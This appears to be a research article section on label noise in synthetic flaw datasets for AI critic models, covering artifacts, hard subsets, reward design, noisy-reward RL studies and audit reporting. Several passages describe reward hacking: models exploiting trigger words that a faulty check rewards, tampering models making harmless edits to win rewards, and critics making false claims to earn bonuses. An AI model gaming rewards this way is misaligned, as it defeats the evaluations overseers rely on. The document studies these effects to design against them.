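A perfect critic would score 91% on this dataset. It could go higher only by agreeing with more of the false descriptions.

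RTLReviewBench shows the effect in real data. Mahmud gave 12 models one hardware module at a time, along with its specification, and asked whether the module was correct. Most of the faulty modules contained real mistakes by code-writing models rather than inserted flaws, but the evidence for each was a failing test, as in many tampering pipelines. Six of the 120 supposed bugs were simulator artifacts. Three of these modules had the right logic but included an explicit delay, so their output reached the test too late. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation.

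The 12 models made 72 judgements of these six modules and called them correct 59 times, which is half of the 118 recorded misses. They flagged the modules the other 13 times, so f is 18%. With an observed catch rate of 91.8% and a noise rate of 5%, the formula gives 95.7%, the same rate Mahmud found on the 114 remaining bugs. The two figures have to match because they come from the same judgements, but the example confirms that the correction works as intended.

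The models also rejected 24% of the correct reference modules, which is close to the 18% of artifacts they rejected. This suggests that when a critic gives only a verdict, its false alarm rate on untouched originals may be a usable substitute for f, at least for edits that change nothing.

The artifacts distorted results most for some of the best reviewers. All three of Gemini 3.8 Flash's recorded misses were artifacts. Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly accepted all six artifacts, which raised its miss rate from 3.5% to 8.3%.

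They also suggested a weakness that the reviewers didn't have. Ten of the 120 supposed bugs came from a fine-tuned code generator, and most of the 12 reviewer models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of them. All of these misses came from the three modules with delays. On the other seven modules, nine of the models missed nothing. A team that believed the apparent miss rate might have spent its effort training reviewers on that generator's code.

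The noise rate was 30% for that generator and less than 3% for everything else, so adjusting its results with the overall 5% would have left most of the false weakness uncorrected. A team that reports scores by group of flaws needs a noise rate for each group. The 5% is also a minimum, because Mahmud looked for artifacts only among modules that differed from the reference on a few test inputs, rather than in a random sample.

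Correcting for noise also doesn't make synthetic flaws representative of natural ones. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 synthetic ones.

### Hard subsets and rewards for rare catches

Researchers often build a "hard" subset from the flaws that strong critics miss, but this subset has a higher share of invalid flaws. In *Tampered ML*, 519 of the 1,858 items (28%) were solved by at most one of three strong models. The rejection rates that Ebadian and colleagues found in each stratum imply that about 252 of all the items are invalid, and that about 158 of those (63%) are among the 519. About 30% of the hard items are therefore invalid, compared with about 7% of the rest.

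The 63% is uncertain because the estimate for the easiest stratum depends on three rejections in 41 reviews. With one rejection the share would have been 77%, and with six it would have been 49%. Reviewers may also have rejected some genuine flaws for being subtle. In all of these cases, the share would still be well above 28%.

Ebadian and colleagues also tested whether different prompts helped, using a subset of 896 items that at least one of the three models had failed. By the same estimates, about 20% of those items are invalid. This probably affects the comparison between prompts less than it affects the absolute scores, since every prompt was tested on the same items.

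Difficulty filtering, which removes every flaw that a critic catches, can quickly add noise, and a better critic can add more. For example, 10,000 candidate flaws might include 500 that are not genuine, a noise rate of 5%. If the critic catches 80% of the genuine flaws and gets credit for 10% of the others, 1,900 genuine and 450 non-genuine flaws remain, so the noise rate rises to 19%. If it catches 95% of the genuine flaws, only 475 of them remain, and the noise rate rises to 49%.

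*FLAWS* is a counterexample. Xi and colleagues kept only about 5% of GPT 5's candidate errors, yet their annotators accepted 57 of the 59 surviving errors they checked. If non-genuine errors had survived the filters as easily as in the calculation above, no more than about 0.2% of the candidates could have been non-genuine. It seems more likely that the filters removed non-genuine errors too.

The way the filters worked makes this plausible. In the step that removed the most errors, GPT 5 was given each error with its explanation and judged whether it was too easy, so this step didn't depend on a critic failing to find anything. In a later step, the model was told that the paper contained an inserted error and had to find the passage. Given that prompt, a model may well point to an altered passage even if the alteration is harmless. With only 59 items checked, the true noise rate could also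 be as high as 12%. The result doesn't show that hard subsets are usually clean, so a team has to audit its own subset to find out whether it is.

Rewards can concentrate noise in the same way. Suppose a team gives a critic a bonus during training for catching flaws that other critics miss. If nearly half of those flaws are not genuine, as in the second filter example, the critic can earn the bonus on the false ones only by making false claims. A tampering model that is rewarded whenever a critic misses its flaw can simply make harmless edits. The first critic misses 20% of genuine flaws but leaves 90% of harmless edits unflagged, so harmless edits earn the reward 4.5 times as often. To avoid this, the team could withhold the reward until a script has run a witness on both versions and confirmed the broken requirement. For work that can't be run, it could limit the bonus to flaws that experts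 have reviewed.

### What noise does in training

Researchers often train critics with reinforcement learning. The critic writes several answers for each item, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When a flaw is not genuine, the check rewards the critic for repeating the false description and gives no reward for saying that the work is sound.

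In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of such scoring errors, most of them about training models to solve mathematics or coding problems. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are. Random errors mostly slow learning, while a model that can learn to trigger an error may stop improving or collapse. Systematic errors that are tied to particular inputs and that the model can't bring about fall in between. They gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. Non-genuine flaws in a fixed dataset mostly belong to this middle group, because a critic doesn't choose which items it sees.

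For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses Youden's J, the same index used to measure auditors. Here J is the chance that the check rewards a right answer minus the chance that it rewards a wrong one. Its theory predicts that a model learns at a speed proportional to J, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

The prediction is encouraging for moderately noisy flaw datasets. Suppose a critic judges whether programs are faulty, and half of the programs are untouched originals. If 10% of the inserted flaws are not genuine, 5% of all labels are wrong. If the wrong labels were spread at random, J would be 0.90, and training would be only about a tenth slower.

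A model that starts learning more slowly can still be behind when training ends. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the code-generation experiments, a model scored 20.8 without noise. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were correct answers being rejected, and 14.6 when most were wrong answers being rewarded.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training can tolerate considerable noise in test results. They trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks and, with a set probability, reversed the test results for the whole group of answers to a task. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89% reached without noise. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. The interval for the 20% setting runs from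 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true loss there could be more than 1 point.

Reversing individual answers was more harmful, even at a rate of 10%. The best score was 86.4%, based on only two runs, compared with 90.0% without noise. Reversing the results for a whole group teaches the model the opposite of what it should learn from that task. But Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a task came up, so over the course of training the model still got the right lesson more often than the wrong one.

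A false description in a flaw dataset stays false every time a critic sees it. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots of this kind.

An experiment by Lv, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, comes closer because it reversed the rewards by question. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5 7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed, so a tolerance measured on one model may not hold for another.

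*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for less optimism. Its main experiments replaced the reference answers with a model's wrong answers, which are more plausible than random ones. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell steadily as the share of these answers rose, ending 9 points below the clean result when all the labels were noisy. The paper also argues that faulty checking programs are often fixable, while wrong annotations are a lasting problem. False reference descriptions are a kind of wrong annotation.

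In the experiment, 16.4% of the answers chosen for being wrong were actually right, so the "fully noisy" data was partly clean. The true drop caused by wrong labels may therefore be larger than 9 points.

The worst failures come from errors that a model can trigger. In a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, the check wrongly rewarded any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the word was "python", and stalled at 64.3% when it was an opening "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause such damage, because using it didn't bring enough reward.

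A critic trained on tampered work could learn similar shortcuts. If many flaws are falsely described as a crash on an empty list, the critic may learn to report that crash for every function that takes a list. Including untouched originals in the training data helps because the critic loses reward for false alarms on them, but it helps less if the false claims share a feature that the originals lack. A dataset in which 5% of the flaws are false in the same way could therefore be worse for training than one in which 15% are false for unrelated reasons.

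None of these experiments trained critics on deliberately inserted flaws. The closest evidence comes from the October 2026 experiment in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, where screening the alleged errors raised a model's rejection rate for invalid mathematical proofs by 4.8, 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points on three test sets.

Those test sets contain 58, 163 and 59 invalid solutions, so the gains amount to rejecting about three, one and one more of them. The reported spread comes from resampling the models' votes and doesn't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. The screening was also done by an untrained copy of the model rather than by human auditors. The copy saw the reference answer and judged each alleged error five times, and the researchers kept the error if the copy judged it serious at least three times. The experiment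 suggests that removing false errors helps, but it can't show how much noise is too much.

In Xu's study of wrongly rejected mathematics answers, also included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, correcting the errors raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. This suggests that cleaner labels bring a modest but worthwhile gain. A team with a noise rate of 5% to 10% and no dominant cause can reasonably go ahead with training. If one recognisable pattern accounts for many of the false flaws, the team should remove that pattern first, even if the overall rate is low.

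### Choosing what to do after an audit

The best response depends on the causes of the noise as well as the rate, so auditors should record why they rejected each flaw.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the dataset | Noise is low compared with the critics' miss rate, or training can tolerate it | The same noise matters more as critics improve |
| Repair one cause | One fault explains most of the bad items, and a program can detect it | Other causes remain |
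| Filter by a general check | The check separates genuine from non-genuine flaws well | It also removes genuine flaws, often the subtle ones |
| Relabel | The flaw is real but its description is wrong, or the edit is provably harmless | Experts have to spend time on each item |
| Discard | The causes are numerous and new flaws are cheap to make | The next batch may have the same problems |

A team can reasonably accept a benchmark with 2% noise if the best critic misses 20% of the flaws, because only about a tenth of the missed flaws are probably not genuine. Once the best critic misses only 4%, that share rises to almost half, and the team should look at the dataset again.

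In the human audit in *X-Coder*, one fault caused 94% of the wrong expected outputs. Some tasks asked for a function with a given name and arguments but didn't say how a program should read its input or print its result, so the pipeline produced tests whose expected output was empty. A simple rule can find these tests, so the audit led the researchers to add a filter that rejects the pattern.

If the filter works as well on the whole dataset as it would on the sample, the share of tasks with wrong expected outputs would fall from 12.7% to less than 1%. At 15 minutes per task, an audit of 150 tasks takes less than 40 hours, which is little time for such an improvement. However, the auditors also found wrong solutions and judged 10% of the tasks not well defined, and a filter for empty outputs will catch those problems only in tasks that also have empty outputs. Inserted flaws may also have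 less uniform errors than the tasks and tests audited here.

General filters involve a harder trade-off. If Ebadian and colleagues had dropped the 290 items that none of the three strong models solved, the estimated noise rate would have fallen from about 14% to 10%. But this would have removed about 191 valid items along with 99 bad ones, and those valid items are the most useful for comparing strong models. Having experts review the 519 items in the two hardest strata and remove only the bad ones would reduce the noise rate to about 6%. At 50 minutes per item, the review would take more than 430 hours, which makes sense for a widely used benchmark but probably not for training data.

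Relabelling keeps flaws that took effort to make. If a tampered function does miscount but the description identifies the wrong line, an expert can correct the description in a few minutes. An edit that auditors can prove is equivalent to the original can also serve as a sound item for measuring false alarms. It may be a better test than the untouched original, because it shows whether a critic flags code merely because it looks altered.

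Labels on the sound items may need correcting too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* rechecked a test set of 200 solutions that experts had already annotated and changed five labels from valid to invalid. A human expert confirmed the changes. Those five were 12% of the 42 solutions originally labeled valid. The study allowed at most 5% wrongful rejections, so under the original labels, a critic that correctly rejected all five would have exceeded the limit.

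Discarding is the simplest option when a tampering model has misunderstood the tasks in many different ways. The team should still keep the auditors' reasons, because the next version of the tampering prompt can address them.

### Why a repaired dataset needs a fresh sample

Measuring a repaired dataset with the old sample is a mistake. If auditors reject 24 of 300 sampled flaws and the team deletes those 24, the sample is clean, but the rest of the dataset still has about 8% noise.

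A filter makes the same mistake harder to see. Engineers who study the 24 rejected flaws might write a rule that removes 18 of them. The old sample would then have 6 bad flaws among the remaining 282, or 2%. But they fitted the rule to those examples, and it might catch only half of the bad flaws elsewhere, which would make the true rate about 4%. *X-Coder* describes its filter but gives no estimate from a second audit, so the figure of less than 1% has not been confirmed by measurement.

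Repairs can also add noise. If a model rewrites all the descriptions of a certain kind, some of the new ones will be wrong, and the old verdicts don't apply to them.

A team that expects to write a filter can avoid some repeat auditing by splitting its audited sample at random into two halves. The engineers use the verdicts from one half to write the filter, then run it on the other half. The flaws that remain there are a fair sample of the filtered dataset, because nobody used them to design the filter. This works only once, since the second half is no longer a fair sample if the engineers use it to revise the filter. Auditors also still have to judge any rewritten items again.

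### What to publish

Gupta and Joshi propose a standard way of reporting errors in training rewards, so that later results are comparable. A synthetic flaw dataset needs something similar. Readers should be able to recalculate the noise rate under their own definition and apply it to their own critic, which requires the counts behind each percentage. A full report would include:

- **Dataset:** the version, the number of flaws after the last filter, and the models or people who inserted them.
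- **Definition:** the written standard for a genuine flaw, the instructions to auditors, and the rule for ambiguous items, with the date on which the team fixed them.
- **Sample:** how the team drew it, the random seed, and the size of each stratum in the dataset and in the sample.
- **Auditors:** how many took part, their expertise, their connection to the project, and what they saw before giving a verdict.
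- **Verdicts:** the answers to each of the four questions, the table of agreement between auditors, and the reasons for rejection, with a count for each type of false flaw.
- **Noise rate:** the estimate and its interval, with ambiguous items counted both ways, for the whole dataset and for any group or hard subset that has its own score.
- **Auditors' errors:** the results on control items, and the noise rate before and after correction.
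- **Repairs:** what the team removed, rewrote or filtered after the audit, and whether the published rate comes from before or after those changes.
- **Critics' scores:** the observed catch rate, the rate of credit on non-genuine flaws, the corrected catch rate with its interval, and the false alarm rate on sound work.
- **Excluded items:** a list of them, and the scores with and without them, as Mahmud gives for the six artifacts.
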